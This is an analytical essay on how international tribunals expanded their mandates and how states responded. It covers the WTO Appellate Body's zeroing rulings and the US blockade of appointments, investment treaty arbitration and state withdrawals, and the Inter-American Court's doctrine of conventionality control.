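The two sales together involve no dumping, because the exporter received 200 for goods with a normal value of 200. An authority that uses zeroing counts the second difference as zero instead of minus 20, divides the remaining 20 by total sales of 200, and charges a 10 per cent duty. If the second sale had been at 140, the average price would have been 110, above the normal value of 100, but the exporter would still have faced a margin of 20 on 220, or about 9 per cent.

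The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which runs American trade policy, defends zeroing as common sense in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). The USTR reasons that an expensive sale to one customer does not help the domestic firm that lost another customer to a cheap sale. But prices vary in any normal business, so zeroing finds some dumping by almost every exporter whose prices sometimes dip below the normal value.

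The WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. In an investigation, an authority should normally compare averages with averages, or single sales with single sales. It may compare an average with single sales when an exporter has aimed low prices at particular buyers, regions or periods. The Appellate Body first ruled on zeroing in *EC – Bed Linen* (2001), and it ruled against the European Community. European officials had sorted Indian bed linen into models, averaged the prices for each model and zeroed the models that were not dumped. The agreement called for an average of "all comparable export transactions", and the Appellate Body reasoned that an authority that zeroes some models does not take all the transactions fully into account. It applied the same reasoning to American duties on Canadian timber in *US – Softwood Lumber V* (2004).

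That reasoning did not apply to the yearly reviews in which the United States calculates what importers finally owe, because the phrase appears only in the rule on investigations. In 2006 and 2007, in cases brought by the European Community and Japan, the Appellate Body ruled against zeroing in reviews on another ground. It held that a margin of dumping exists only for the exporter's product as a whole, not for a single sale. An authority that ignores the high-priced sales therefore charges more than the true margin. USTR complains that the Appellate Body kept changing its reasons to reach the same conclusion, and these cases give that complaint some support.

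The Anti-Dumping Agreement also contains a rule of deference that the other WTO agreements lack. If a provision has more than one permissible reading, a panel must accept a national measure that rests on one of them. Between 2005 and 2007, three panels in a row found that the agreement allowed zeroing in reviews, which is good evidence that the American reading was at least permissible. The Appellate Body reversed all three. In *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, the law professor Robert Howse explains that it ignored the deference rule because it could not reconcile the rule with the general law of treaty interpretation. The methods of the Vienna Convention are supposed to lead to one meaning, so an interpreter who trusts them never finds the second permissible reading that the deference rule requires.

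### Past reports and "cogent reasons"

The last of the three panels, in *US – Stainless Steel (Mexico)*, knew that the Appellate Body had already decided the question and declined to follow it. The panel was formally entitled to do so, because a WTO report binds only the parties to that dispute. In April 2008 the Appellate Body accepted this but held that panels could not simply disregard its earlier rulings. It noted that governments rely on the reasoning in adopted reports, that the dispute system exists to provide "security and predictability", and that the treaty had placed an appeal above the panels. It concluded that, absent cogent reasons, an adjudicator should answer the same legal question in the same way in a later case.

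Of the Appellate Body's steps, this is the clearest case of mandate expansion, because it changed the effect of rulings on non-parties. A government that had never taken part in a zeroing dispute could now expect to lose one. USTR objects that panels have no power to treat an earlier reading as controlling, and that only the WTO's members collectively can adopt interpretations binding on everyone, a power they have never used. Still, the Appellate Body had a good practical argument. Without some respect for past rulings, each new panel could have reopened zeroing, and a government that had changed its law would have had no assurance that others must do the same. In a 2009 zeroing appeal, one of the three Appellate Body members hearing the case wrote, anonymously as the rules require, that both sides had arguments of substance but that every debate must end at some point.

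The United States lost this debate and largely complied. Its Commerce Department stopped zeroing in ordinary investigations in 2007 and in reviews in 2012, but kept it for exporters suspected of targeted low pricing. The Appellate Body rejected that use too, in *US – Washing Machines* (2016). In April 2019 a panel hearing a Canadian complaint departed from the 2016 ruling and sided with the United States. Canada's appeal is still undecided.

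### The other complaints

The ruling on public bodies had larger stakes because it concerned China. The WTO's subsidy rules apply to financial contributions by "a government or any public body", but the agreement does not define "public body". American officials treated Chinese state-owned companies as public bodies because the state controlled them, and imposed duties on manufacturers that bought cheap steel, rubber and petrochemicals from those companies. A panel agreed, but in 2011 the Appellate Body reversed it, holding that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority, and that state ownership alone did not prove this. It upheld the American finding that China's state-owned banks were public bodies, for which officials had better evidence. The Hinrich Foundation (2025), which studies trade policy, says the ruling severely undercut American confidence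 in the WTO as a place to resolve disputes with China.

Safeguards are temporary tariffs against sudden surges of imports. In a 2001 case about lamb, the Appellate Body held that a government must demonstrate "unforeseen developments" before it imposes one, and must do so in its authorities' published report. GATT mentions unforeseen developments, but neither GATT nor the later Safeguards Agreement says that the report must demonstrate them. Alan Sykes, a Stanford law professor quoted by the Hinrich Foundation, thinks the Appellate Body never gave a coherent account of when safeguards are allowed. USTR claims that all but one of the safeguards challenged at the WTO failed.

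Washington also accused the Appellate Body of issuing advisory opinions, meaning findings that the dispute did not require. In a 2016 case between Panama and Argentina, for example, it reversed the panel on a question that the rest of the case depended on, then interpreted the remaining provisions anyway. The Understanding gives some support to both sides. Its stated aim is to settle disputes, but it also requires the Appellate Body to address each issue the parties raise on appeal.

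The complaint about deadlines is simpler. Under the treaty text, an appeal may "in no case" take more than 90 days. According to USTR, the Appellate Body generally met this limit until 2011 and routinely exceeded it afterwards. It also let its members finish their cases after their terms had expired, under working procedures it had written itself. A late ruling doesn't add to a government's obligations to its trading partners, but a body that excuses itself from a clear rule weakens its claim to be only applying the text.

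### The case against the Appellate Body and the defence

The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* (2021), written for American legislators, sorts the charges into two groups. Seven concern the Appellate Body's conduct as a tribunal. Besides those already described, they include second-guessing panels on facts and on the meaning of domestic law, declining to make recommendations about measures that had expired during the case, and intruding on the work of other WTO bodies. The second group concerns the substance of its rulings, mainly on subsidies, anti-dumping duties, safeguards and technical standards for products, where the Appellate Body is accused of creating obligations that no government had agreed to.

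Both rest on an argument about consent. USTR argues that Americans should not have to obey "three individuals sitting in Geneva" when neither their government nor Congress has approved the rule. It also blames the Appellate Body for turning the WTO from a place to negotiate into a place to litigate, and claims that the members have agreed no substantive new rules since the organisation began. That is an exaggeration, since an agreement on customs procedures entered into force in 2017, but negotiations had been slow. Governments that cannot get a new rule by consensus have a strong incentive to seek it by litigating over the existing text.

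According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the Appellate Body argue that it had few resources, that the provisions on its own procedure and many of the obligations it had to interpret were ambiguous, and that treaty interpretation is flexible by nature. In 2016 all the living former Appellate Body members wrote that a government's disagreement with a ruling does not necessarily mean that the body exceeded its mandate.

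This defence is strongest on public bodies, where the text left a real gap, and weakest on the deadline. On zeroing, the first rulings followed the wording closely, but the later ones did what the rule of deference was meant to prevent. The Appellate Body quoted dictionaries and insisted that it was applying the words, yet it was accused of making law, just like the European Court, which had appealed openly to the spirit of a treaty.

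### From one blocked seat to an empty body

Congress was already uneasy in 2002, when it told American negotiators to seek more deference for the agencies that investigate foreign trade practices. Pressure on appointments began in 2011, when the Obama administration decided not to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, whom the United States itself had nominated. In 2014 it opposed Kenya's candidate, James Gathii. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing "abstract discussions" in the rulings he had joined. WTO members later filled his seat with American consent, so the United States was still targeting an individual judge.

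From 2017 the Trump administration refused every appointment to the Appellate Body. The terms of two of the last three members ended in December 2019, and from 11 December the body no longer had the three members it needed to hear a case. The last member left in November 2020.

Alter thought appointments were the means governments still had of influencing independent judges, but she had in mind choosing between candidates. Leaving every seat empty is a much stronger measure, and a single government could do it because appointments required consensus. It also meant the United States did not have to leave the WTO, which the Hinrich Foundation thinks would have seriously harmed US interests in services trade and intellectual property.

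Overreach may not fully explain the blockade. In late 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that would have restated the 90-day limit, barred advisory findings and confirmed that past reports do not bind. The United States rejected it, arguing that the members first had to understand why the Appellate Body had felt free to break rules that were already clear. The Biden administration kept the blockade and also repudiated panel rulings against measures the United States had defended on national security grounds, though the Appellate Body had not reviewed those rulings. An objection to binding adjudication itself would explain all of this, including the parts that complaints about particular rulings do not. Yet the United States had filed more complaints than any other member, 124 to the European Union's 114, so its objection seems to have grown from experience with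 the system.

### Appeals into the void

A panel report cannot take effect while an appeal against it is pending, and governments can still appeal even though the Appellate Body has no members. If the losing government appeals, the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt the report, monitor compliance or authorise retaliation unless the parties agree to treat the report as final. The losing side has therefore recovered the veto it had under GATT.

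Trade officials call this appealing into the void. The director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 such appeals, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Naidu (2026) counts more than 30 in *Into the Void*, a note for the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries. That total probably includes appeals that were already waiting in 2019. By Naidu's count, developing countries filed more than half of the total. Governments that publicly oppose the US blockade, including China, have also appealed into the void.

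Members still bring cases. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new disputes as of October 2026 and quotes the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calling it a myth that the system does not function. Many losing governments do not appeal. Others and the winner agree to postpone the decision, as China and Turkey did over a July 2026 panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric cars. But the winner makes these bargains knowing that the loser could freeze the case at any moment.

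Howse read the panel reports issued between the Appellate Body's collapse and 2023 and found that panels still followed its case law, usually without the parties asking them to reconsider it. In a dispute over avocados between Costa Rica and Mexico, the panel began its analysis from a summary of the Appellate Body's approach. The blockade removed the power to enforce but left the Appellate Body's interpretive authority largely intact, so American officials who had hoped to be rid of its precedents gained only the power to ignore the results.

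### The Inflation Reduction Act case

The United States made the most awkward of these appeals. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits to clean energy projects, with a bonus for those that used enough American material, including steel and iron. China complained in March 2024. On 30 January 2026 a panel found that the bonus discriminated against imports and was a prohibited subsidy. The United States had contested neither point and relied entirely on an exception for measures that protect public morals, claiming that the credits responded to unfair competition.

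To decide whether the bonus was designed for that purpose, the panel examined the statute, the legislative record and how the credits worked. Ministers and senators had talked about supply chains and domestic manufacturing. Projects with foreign steel still qualified for the basic credit, which makes little sense if the steel was morally objectionable, and the steel rule excluded steel from Japan and Canada as well as China. Naidu traces this design test to an Appellate Body report on seal products, so the panel applied the Appellate Body's case law against the government that had closed that body.

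The United States appealed in late February. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that at the committee's meeting on 24 February the United States also blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal by 130 members to start filling the seats. China cannot obtain permission to retaliate, and the United States can keep the bonus without facing retaliation. Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, whom Naidu quotes, thought the exceptions for conservation or health would have made a more plausible defence. Naidu argues that the quality of a legal argument matters less to a government that can keep a ruling from taking effect.

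### Arbitration as a substitute

In April 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement so that they could still appeal rulings in disputes with one another. It uses Article 25 of the Understanding, which lets parties to a dispute choose arbitration. Participants promise in advance that three arbitrators from a standing list of ten will hear any appeal between them. The award binds the parties because they agreed to accept it, so the committee does not have to adopt it and no outsider can block it. The ordinary rules on compliance and retaliation then apply. About thirty members had joined by August 2025, but not the United States or India.

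The arrangement has produced few awards. One concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe, and another China's protection of intellectual property. The Hinrich Foundation counts a third, on Turkish rules for medicines, but Howse points out that the European Union and Turkey agreed on that arbitration separately. In the fries case, the arbitrators largely kept to the Appellate Body's case law and revived the neglected rule of deference in anti-dumping cases, which addressed one of the United States' oldest complaints. The Hinrich Foundation adds that the arbitrators have met their deadlines and written shorter reports. The United States has not joined, which is further evidence that better conduct by the judges would not have satisfied it.

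The European Union has also tried to discourage appeals into the void. Since 2021 its law has allowed it to retaliate when it wins before a panel and the other side makes such an appeal and refuses arbitration. Few members have a market large enough to copy this.

### The position in 2026

At their 2022 ministerial conference, the members promised a fully working dispute system by 2024. They missed that date, and ministers did not repair the system when they met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. They also failed to agree on extending their moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which dated from 1998 and lapsed on 30 March. The members then began a new round of reform talks, with dispute settlement on a separate track under the committee. The European Union had proposed to take up dispute settlement "when the conditions are right", while the African members wanted both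 levels of the system restored for everyone.

The American position has hardened. In July 2025 USTR promised to reflect on how far reform was possible. In April 2026 it said that other members would have to reflect on whether a reformed system was achievable at all before engagement could be productive (*U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026). It also criticised the proposal to fill the Appellate Body's vacant seats as an attempt to restore the conditions that had caused the problems.

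On 24 November 2026 Colombia presented that proposal for the 102nd time, now on behalf of 132 members, and argued that the treaty obliges them to fill vacancies as they arise. The United States refused again. It cited 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019 and would not accept a working Appellate Body while reform talks continued. In October, members discussed making panel reports final as one option. Losing governments could then no longer appeal into the void, but no higher body could correct a panel's mistakes.

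## Investment tribunals and the states that rewrote or left their treaties

The United States stopped the Appellate Body by refusing to fill its seats. No government can do that to investment tribunals, because the two sides appoint the arbitrators for a single case and the tribunal dissolves after its award. Governments that disliked the awards had to reinterpret, rewrite or leave the treaties instead, and most of these measures worked slowly or only in part.

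### How a claim works

In a bilateral investment treaty, two states promise to protect each other's investors. The typical treaty is a few pages long. It forbids expropriation without compensation, guarantees "fair and equitable treatment", and includes a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles investors to treatment as good as the state gives investors from any third country. Langford, Behn and Fauchald, in *Backlash and State Strategies in International Investment Law*, count more than 3,500 bilateral and regional investment treaties.

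In most of these treaties, each state also consents in advance to arbitration with any investor from the other state. The investor needs no contract with the government and usually need not try the local courts first. Van Harten (2012), in *Arbitrator Behaviour in Asymmetrical Adjudication*, calls the arrangement asymmetrical because investors can sue states, while states can only defend themselves or, occasionally, bring a counterclaim.

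Many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that administers cases under a 1965 convention. The investor normally chooses one arbitrator and the state another, and a third presides. The losing side cannot appeal, and every ICSID member state must enforce an award of damages like a final judgment of its own courts. A committee can annul an award for a few serious defects, such as a manifest excess of powers, but not for errors of law. In 2007 a committee found manifest errors of law in an award that ordered Argentina to pay the American company CMS $133 million, but left the damages in place.

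### Fair and equitable treatment

The Spanish company Tecmed owned a hazardous-waste landfill near Hermosillo in northern Mexico. In 1998, after local protests, the Mexican environmental agency refused to renew its permit. The treaty between Spain and Mexico guaranteed fair and equitable treatment according to international law but did not define that treatment. In 2003 the tribunal hearing Tecmed's claim held that the state must not upset the "basic expectations" on which the investor had relied. It added that an investor expects the state to act consistently and "totally transparently", so that the investor can know in advance all the rules that will govern its investment.

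The clause did not mention expectations. The tribunal derived them from the principle of good faith. Its award of about $5.5 million did not depend on them, because it had already found that Mexico had expropriated the landfill. The lawyer Zachary Douglas objected that the test described perfect regulation in a perfect world. If the test were read literally, almost any unwelcome change of policy would breach it. In *Saluka v Czech Republic* (2006), another tribunal agreed that a literal reading would be unrealistic, and weighed the investor's expectations against the state's right to regulate. It still called legitimate expectations the dominant element of the standard.

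### Borrowing a procedure from another treaty

Emilio Maffezini, an Argentine investor in a Spanish chemicals business, went to ICSID without first suing in Spain. The treaty between Argentina and Spain required investors to spend 18 months in the local courts before arbitration. Spain's treaty with Chile required only six months of negotiation, and Maffezini argued that the most-favoured-nation clause in his own treaty entitled him to the Chilean terms. In January 2000 the tribunal agreed, because the clause covered "all matters" subject to the treaty and the arbitrators considered access to arbitration closely tied to protecting investors. They set some limits. For instance, an investor could not use the clause to avoid a treaty term that made the choice between local courts and arbitration final.

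Five years later, the tribunal in *Plama v Bulgaria* refused a similar request. Plama, a Cypriot company, had bought a Bulgarian oil refinery. The treaty between Bulgaria and Cyprus allowed arbitration only over the amount of compensation for expropriation, so Plama tried to use the wider arbitration clause in Bulgaria's treaty with Finland. The arbitrators held that a state's consent to arbitration must be clear, so a most-favoured-nation clause does not import another treaty's dispute procedure unless the parties plainly meant it to. Plama's request went further than Maffezini's, which was to skip a waiting period, because Bulgaria had never agreed to arbitrate these matters with Cypriots. But the tribunal rejected the *Maffezini* principle itself, not just its extension. Plama could continue under the Energy Charter Treaty but lost in 2008.

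*Maffezini* expanded access to arbitration by letting an investor in on terms that his own treaty did not offer. After a 2004 tribunal followed it in a case against Argentina, Argentina and Panama exchanged notes declaring that the clause in their treaty did not cover dispute settlement. Two governments could make such a declaration quickly, but it applied only to their own treaty.

### Precedent without a court

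An award binds only the parties to the case, and no higher court makes tribunals agree. Even so, *A Response to the Criticism against ISDS by EFILA* (Alvarez, Blasikiewicz and colleagues, 2016), a defence of the system by a European federation of arbitration specialists, accepts that tribunals refer extensively to earlier awards. Van Harten cites Ole Kristian Fauchald's study of 92 ICSID decisions, which found that tribunals relied heavily on ICSID case law but often departed from it.

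The Tecmed test spread in this way to a different treaty in 2004, when a tribunal applied it to a Malaysian developer's claim against Chile. Chile asked for annulment. In 2007 the annulment committee doubted that an investor's expectations could be the source of a state's obligations, but it let the award stand. Also in 2007, the tribunal in *Saipem v Bangladesh* held that it had a duty to follow solutions established in a series of consistent cases unless it had compelling reasons not to. The French arbitrator Brigitte Stern disagreed, writing in a 2010 case against Ecuador that she considered it her duty to decide each case on its own merits, whatever the trend in earlier decisions.

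Awards can work as precedent even though no rule makes them binding on later tribunals, because lawyers on both sides argue from them and a small group of arbitrators keeps encountering them. Van Harten reports a finding by José Augusto Fontoura Costa that 12 people held nearly a quarter of all appointments in ICSID cases up to 2009 and sat in 60 per cent of the cases. The effect is weaker than at the WTO, since a tribunal that disagrees with an earlier award can decline to follow it, as the *Plama* arbitrators did. But tribunals may still interpret a state's treaty using awards made under treaties it never signed.

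### Van Harten's count

Van Harten read every public English-language award on jurisdiction in the treaty cases known by May 2010, 140 cases in all, to test whether arbitrators generally interpret their own authority broadly. He chose seven disputed questions about whether a claim could proceed. For each, he defined in advance an expansive answer, which favoured hearing claims and exposed states to more liability, and a restrictive one. He did not count answers where the treaty expressly settled the question. He recorded each arbitrator's position separately, which gave 515 decisions in 100 cases.

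| Question | Expansive answer | Decisions | Share expansive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an investor claim through a chain of companies that runs through a third country? | Yes | 69 | 82% |
| Must an "investment" meet extra tests, such as bringing in capital? | No | 116 | 72% |
| Can a minority shareholder claim for more than the value of its own shares, or without a treaty right to claim? | Yes | 72 | 92% |
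| Can a claim proceed despite a duty to use another forum, or a parallel case? | Yes | 165 | 83% |
| Does a most-favoured-nation clause cover dispute procedure? | Yes | 60 | 50% |
| Must the state prove that an investment was corrupt or lacked approval? | Yes | 27 | 67% |
| Can people sue a state of which they are citizens? | Yes | 6 | 0% |

About three-quarters of the decisions were expansive, and the proportion did not change significantly over time. Arbitrators were more likely to make expansive decisions when the investor came from a major capital-exporting country. They did so in 128 of 140 decisions on American claims and 42 of 49 on British ones, but in only 13 of 24 on German ones. All 15 decisions on claims against the United States were restrictive, though they came from only three cases.

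A later count by Van Harten is more direct evidence of expansion because it concerns conditions that the treaties expressly imposed. Tribunals let the claim proceed in 14 of 19 cases in which the investor had not observed the waiting period, and in 15 of 17 cases in which the investor appeared not to have complied with a clause requiring them to choose between arbitration and another forum.

### Objections to the count

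The 515 decisions are not independent, because the three members of a tribunal usually sign the same reasoning. Van Harten counts only 180 separate rulings on the seven questions. A three-to-one split among 180 would still be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the overlap weakens the statistics but not the basic finding. The coding is harder to assess. The coders agreed on the direction of 98.7 per cent of answers, but the second coder, Van Harten himself, could see the first coder's choices. They agreed on whether a question had come up in only 74.7 per cent of cases.

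His benchmark is also questionable. He tests the results against an even split, but a neutral reader need not resolve ambiguous clauses for investors and states equally often. Many treaties say their purpose is to protect investment, and the Vienna Convention tells interpreters to consider purpose. Alvarez and colleagues argue that states deliberately chose broad wording to attract investors. They add that accepting jurisdiction does not mean favouring the investor on the merits, and cite UN figures for 274 concluded cases, of which states won 43 per cent, investors won 31 per cent, and the parties settled the rest. They concede that such figures cannot show whether investors win more often than they should. The figures also do not measure mandate expansion, since a tribunal that takes a case it should have declined has enlarged its authority even if the state wins.

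Van Harten suspected that arbitrators' interests influenced their decisions, since only investors can start cases and arbitrators need cases to earn fees, but he stressed that his data could not prove this. Rao (2019), in *Empirical Essays on the Institutional Design of Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, used his data, which had grown to 521 decisions, and again found that 76 per cent were expansive. But in a separate study of ICSID votes, she found no evidence that arbitrators voted to win reappointment or to reward those who had appointed them before. That makes the simplest financial explanation less likely. Another possible explanation is that people who specialise in investment arbitration tend to think it should be widely available.

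### Whether tribunals became more cautious

By the late 2000s, criticism was loud enough to give arbitrators reason to respond. In *Managing Backlash*, Langford and Behn (2016) used a new database of treaty cases to study a shift in outcomes. They describe arbitrators as "conditionally reflexive", meaning they respond to both criticism and support from states, especially vocal, influential and developed ones. This is compatible with Van Harten's flat trend, because he coded answers to legal questions up to 2010, while Langford and Behn examined who won. Outcomes are indirect evidence of a change in interpretation, since they can also change because investors bring weaker claims or governments defend themselves better.

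If the finding is right, a complaint from the United States influences arbitrators more than one from Bolivia. Langford and colleagues add that arbitrators may become less deferential when they regard a state's tactics as abusive. The states with the least influence therefore had the most reason to try something stronger than criticism.

### The NAFTA note

Canada, Mexico and the United States had the easiest way to correct a tribunal, because their North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) let a commission of their three trade ministers issue interpretations that bound tribunals. NAFTA required treatment "in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001 the tribunal in *Pope and Talbot v Canada*, a case about export quotas on timber, read fairness as an obligation beyond what international law already required. On 31 July 2001 the ministers issued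 a note that limited the clause to the minimum standard of treatment in customary international law, and added that a breach of another rule did not by itself breach the clause.

The *Pope and Talbot* tribunal had not yet decided damages. In May 2002 it said the note looked more like an amendment than an interpretation, which would have put it beyond the ministers' power. It applied the note anyway and found that Canada had still breached the clause by subjecting the company to a hostile and burdensome audit. It awarded about $460,000.

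Later tribunals were more respectful of the note. The arbitrators in *ADF v United States* (2003) thought that no source on the treaty's meaning could be more authentic than all the parties speaking together. The note ended the argument that the fairness requirement went beyond customary law, but arbitrators still had to decide what customary law required. In 2004 another NAFTA tribunal brought investors' expectations back in a milder form, holding that a government's breach of promises on which an investor had reasonably relied was relevant to that question.

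The override was possible because only three governments had to agree and investors had sued all of them. In 2020 they replaced NAFTA with an agreement that ended new investor claims between Canada and the United States after a three-year transition and restricted claims between the United States and Mexico.

### Rewriting the treaties

Elsewhere, governments put their corrections into new treaties. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *From a Backlash Against Investment Arbitration to a Backlash by Investment Arbitrators?*, they clarified the main standards, dropped controversial clauses and added exceptions. But tribunals still interpret the new wording. The 2008 trade agreement between Canada and Colombia had an exception for environmental measures. When Colombia restricted mining in a high-altitude wetland, the Canadian company Eco Oro sued, and both governments argued that the exception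 excluded liability. In 2021 the tribunal held that the exception let Colombia adopt the measure but did not free it from paying compensation. Colombia paid no damages because the company failed to prove its loss.

### Leaving ICSID

Bolivia gave notice of withdrawal from the ICSID Convention in 2007, Ecuador in 2009, Venezuela in 2012 and Honduras in 2024. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice and does not affect consent the state gave before its notice. Tribunals disagreed over whether a treaty's general offer to arbitrate counts as such consent, or whether the investor must have accepted it first. In 2017 two tribunals reached opposite conclusions about claims investors had filed against Venezuela during the six months.

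Withdrawing from ICSID closes one forum but leaves a state's investment treaties in force, and many of them let the investor choose other arbitration rules. Bolivia and Ecuador therefore began terminating their treaties too. Langford and colleagues considered the two countries the closest to a full exit, but found that no state had completed one by July 2017. Ecuador rejoined ICSID in 2021 under a new government.

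### India's terminations

India first lost a treaty case in 2011, to the Australian company White Industries, which had waited nine years for Indian courts to enforce a commercial award. India's treaty with Australia did not promise investors an effective way to enforce their rights, but its treaty with Kuwait did. The tribunal applied that promise through the most-favoured-nation clause in the treaty with Australia. Borrowing a substantive protection is less controversial than borrowing a procedure, but it still made India liable for breaking a promise it had not made to Australia.

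India's 2015 model treaty omits the most-favoured-nation clause and fair and equitable treatment, and requires investors to spend five years pursuing local remedies. From 2016 India gave notice to end more than fifty older treaties. It gained control over the terms of future agreements, though few partners accepted the model as written. India reduced the five-year requirement to three years in its 2024 treaty with the United Arab Emirates.

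### Sunset clauses

Investors who were already in India kept their protection after termination. Most investment treaties contain a sunset clause, which continues to protect investments made before the exit, usually for 10 to 20 years. The clause exists because a company cannot move a mine or power station when the host government changes its mind. Without it, a state could promise protection to attract investment, then end that protection on a year's notice.

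Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects energy investments among some fifty states, on 1 January 2016, but the treaty's 20-year sunset clause protects earlier investments until 1 January 2036. The British company Rockhopper had bought into an oil field off the Adriatic coast in 2014, and Italy refused it a production licence after banning drilling near the shore. Rockhopper sued in 2017, more than a year after Italy had left, and a tribunal awarded it €190 million in August 2022. An ICSID committee annulled the award in June 2025 because of a defect in the tribunal's composition, a ground unrelated to the sunset clause.

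The states that made a treaty can also agree to cancel its sunset clause, as the Czech Republic did with several partners before ending their treaties. Cancelling the clause takes the consent of both governments, whereas either can usually terminate the treaty alone.

### Achmea, Komstroy and the Energy Charter

In Europe, the strongest opposition to investment tribunals came from another enforcer, the European Court of Justice. A tribunal had ordered Slovakia to pay the Dutch insurer Achmea €22.1 million for banning health insurers from distributing profits. Slovakia challenged the award in Germany, where the tribunal had its legal seat, and the German court referred the case to the Court of Justice. In March 2018 the Court held that the treaty's arbitration clause was incompatible with EU law, because the arbitrators might have to interpret EU law but could not refer questions to the Court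 as national courts can, and German courts could review their award only narrowly. The Court was protecting the system it had built on direct effect and primacy. The German court then set the award aside.

In *Komstroy* (2021) the Court extended this reasoning to claims by EU investors against EU states under the Energy Charter Treaty. It did not need to rule on such claims, because the dispute was between a Ukrainian company and Moldova, neither from the EU. USTR had accused the Appellate Body of also ruling on questions it did not need to decide.

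Investment tribunals mostly refused to follow the European Court. They reasoned that their authority came from the investment treaty and international law, and that the Court could not take it away. A prominent exception was the tribunal in *Green Power v Spain* (2022), which had its seat in Sweden and declined jurisdiction because EU law applied there. As in the dispute with the German constitutional judges, each body ruled on the limits of its own authority. Whether investors can collect depends on where they try. Courts in the EU will not enforce such awards, but in 2023 the High Court of Australia allowed investors to have one against Spain recognised there.

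In May 2020, 23 EU states also agreed to end the investment treaties among themselves and cancel the sunset clauses. India could not cancel such clauses alone, but these states could because both sides of each treaty wanted it to end.

They could not do the same for the Energy Charter Treaty, which has many members outside the EU. After attempts to modernise it stalled, France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023, the United Kingdom in April 2025 and the EU itself in June 2025. The EU and nearly all its members have declared that the treaty's sunset clause does not apply between them. A Japanese or Swiss investor who invested in Germany before it left can still sue until December 2043.

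### The UN talks

Since 2017 governments have been discussing general reform in Working Group III of the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). They have adopted a code of conduct for arbitrators and agreed to set up an advisory centre for states that need help with their defence, but they have not replaced the ad hoc tribunals. According to CCSI's *Process & Power Imbalances Exposed*, written after the group's September 2025 session, investors had filed more than 500 treaty cases since the talks began.

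In January 2026 the group confirmed that new procedural rules would form a protocol, according to IISD's *UNCITRAL Working Group III Advances ISDS Reform but Progress Remains Slow*. In March it worked on draft statutes for a permanent tribunal and a permanent appellate body, and delegates were still debating whether the tribunal should also hear disputes between states. The UN General Assembly has given the group an extra week of meetings in both 2026 and 2027, and ICLRC's *Progress of ISDS Reform* says the work is planned to end in 2027.

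A permanent appellate body could correct legal errors like those in the CMS award and settle disagreements like the one between *Maffezini* and *Plama*. It would also move the power to interpret treaties from hundreds of temporary tribunals to a few judges, whose readings would be harder to ignore. Governments would gain control over appointments and could choose more cautious judges or, as at the WTO, leave the seats empty.

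## The Inter-American Court and conventionality control

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights in San José, Costa Rica, depends on national courts much more than investment tribunals do, which need them mainly to collect money. It has seven judges, hears few cases and often cannot make governments obey. In 2006 it announced that every national judge must refuse to apply domestic law that conflicts with the American Convention on Human Rights as the Court interprets it. The Court calls this duty conventionality control. Some national courts accepted the duty, while others refused to follow the Court's rulings or denied that the Court had jurisdiction.

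### What the Convention provides

Members of the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the Americas, adopted the *American Convention on Human Rights* in 1969, and it entered into force in 1978. A state that ratifies the Convention must make a separate declaration under Article 62 to accept the Court's jurisdiction, and it may limit that declaration to a period or to particular cases. Individuals can only petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, because only the Commission or a state can bring a case to the Court.

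The Court's judgments are final. Article 63 lets it order a state to remedy the consequences of a violation and pay compensation. Under Article 68, states undertake to comply "in any case to which they are parties", and the injured party can use domestic procedures to collect damages. For other orders, the Convention relies on publicity. The Court reports states that don't comply to the OAS General Assembly.

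The Convention does not specify what national judges should do when a statute conflicts with it. The closest provision is Article 2, which requires states to adopt the legislative "or other measures" needed to give effect to the rights, "in accordance with their constitutional processes". The Convention also has no equivalent of the preliminary references on which the European Court of Justice based direct effect.

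### Barrios Altos

On the night of 3 November 1991, six armed members of the Colina Group, an army death squad, burst into a party in the Barrios Altos district of Lima, killed 15 people and wounded four. In April 1995 a judge, Antonia Saquicuray, opened an investigation. In June, Peru's Congress granted an amnesty to soldiers, police and civilians for human rights violations since 1980. Saquicuray refused to apply it because it breached the constitution and the American Convention. The Inter-American Court would later call this kind of check against the Convention "conventionality control". Congress then passed a second law forbidding judges to review the amnesty, and an appeal court closed the case and ordered an inquiry into her conduct.

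By the time the case reached the Court, Peru was trying to leave its jurisdiction. In July 1999 President Alberto Fujimori's government withdrew its Article 62 declaration with immediate effect, while remaining a party to the Convention. The Court rejected the withdrawal that September, reasoning that the Convention has no procedure for withdrawing the declaration alone, so a state can leave the Court only by denouncing the whole treaty with a year's notice. Article 62 does not mention withdrawal, and the Court's reading made it harder for a state to leave. In August 2000 a Peruvian diplomat returned the Barrios Altos papers to the Court. Fujimori fell from power in November, and the new government restored the Court's jurisdiction and accepted responsibility for the killings.

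The Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided *Case of Barrios Altos v. Peru* (2001) on 14 March 2001, the day of the hearing. It found that the amnesty had denied the victims' families a hearing and judicial protection, and that Peru had breached its duty to adapt its law. It also held that the two amnesty laws "lack legal effect". International courts normally find that a state has broken its obligations and leave it to change its law. Ferrer Mac Gregor, in *Conventionality Control*, quotes the international lawyer Antonio Cassese, who considered this the first time an international court had found national laws void within the state that adopted them.

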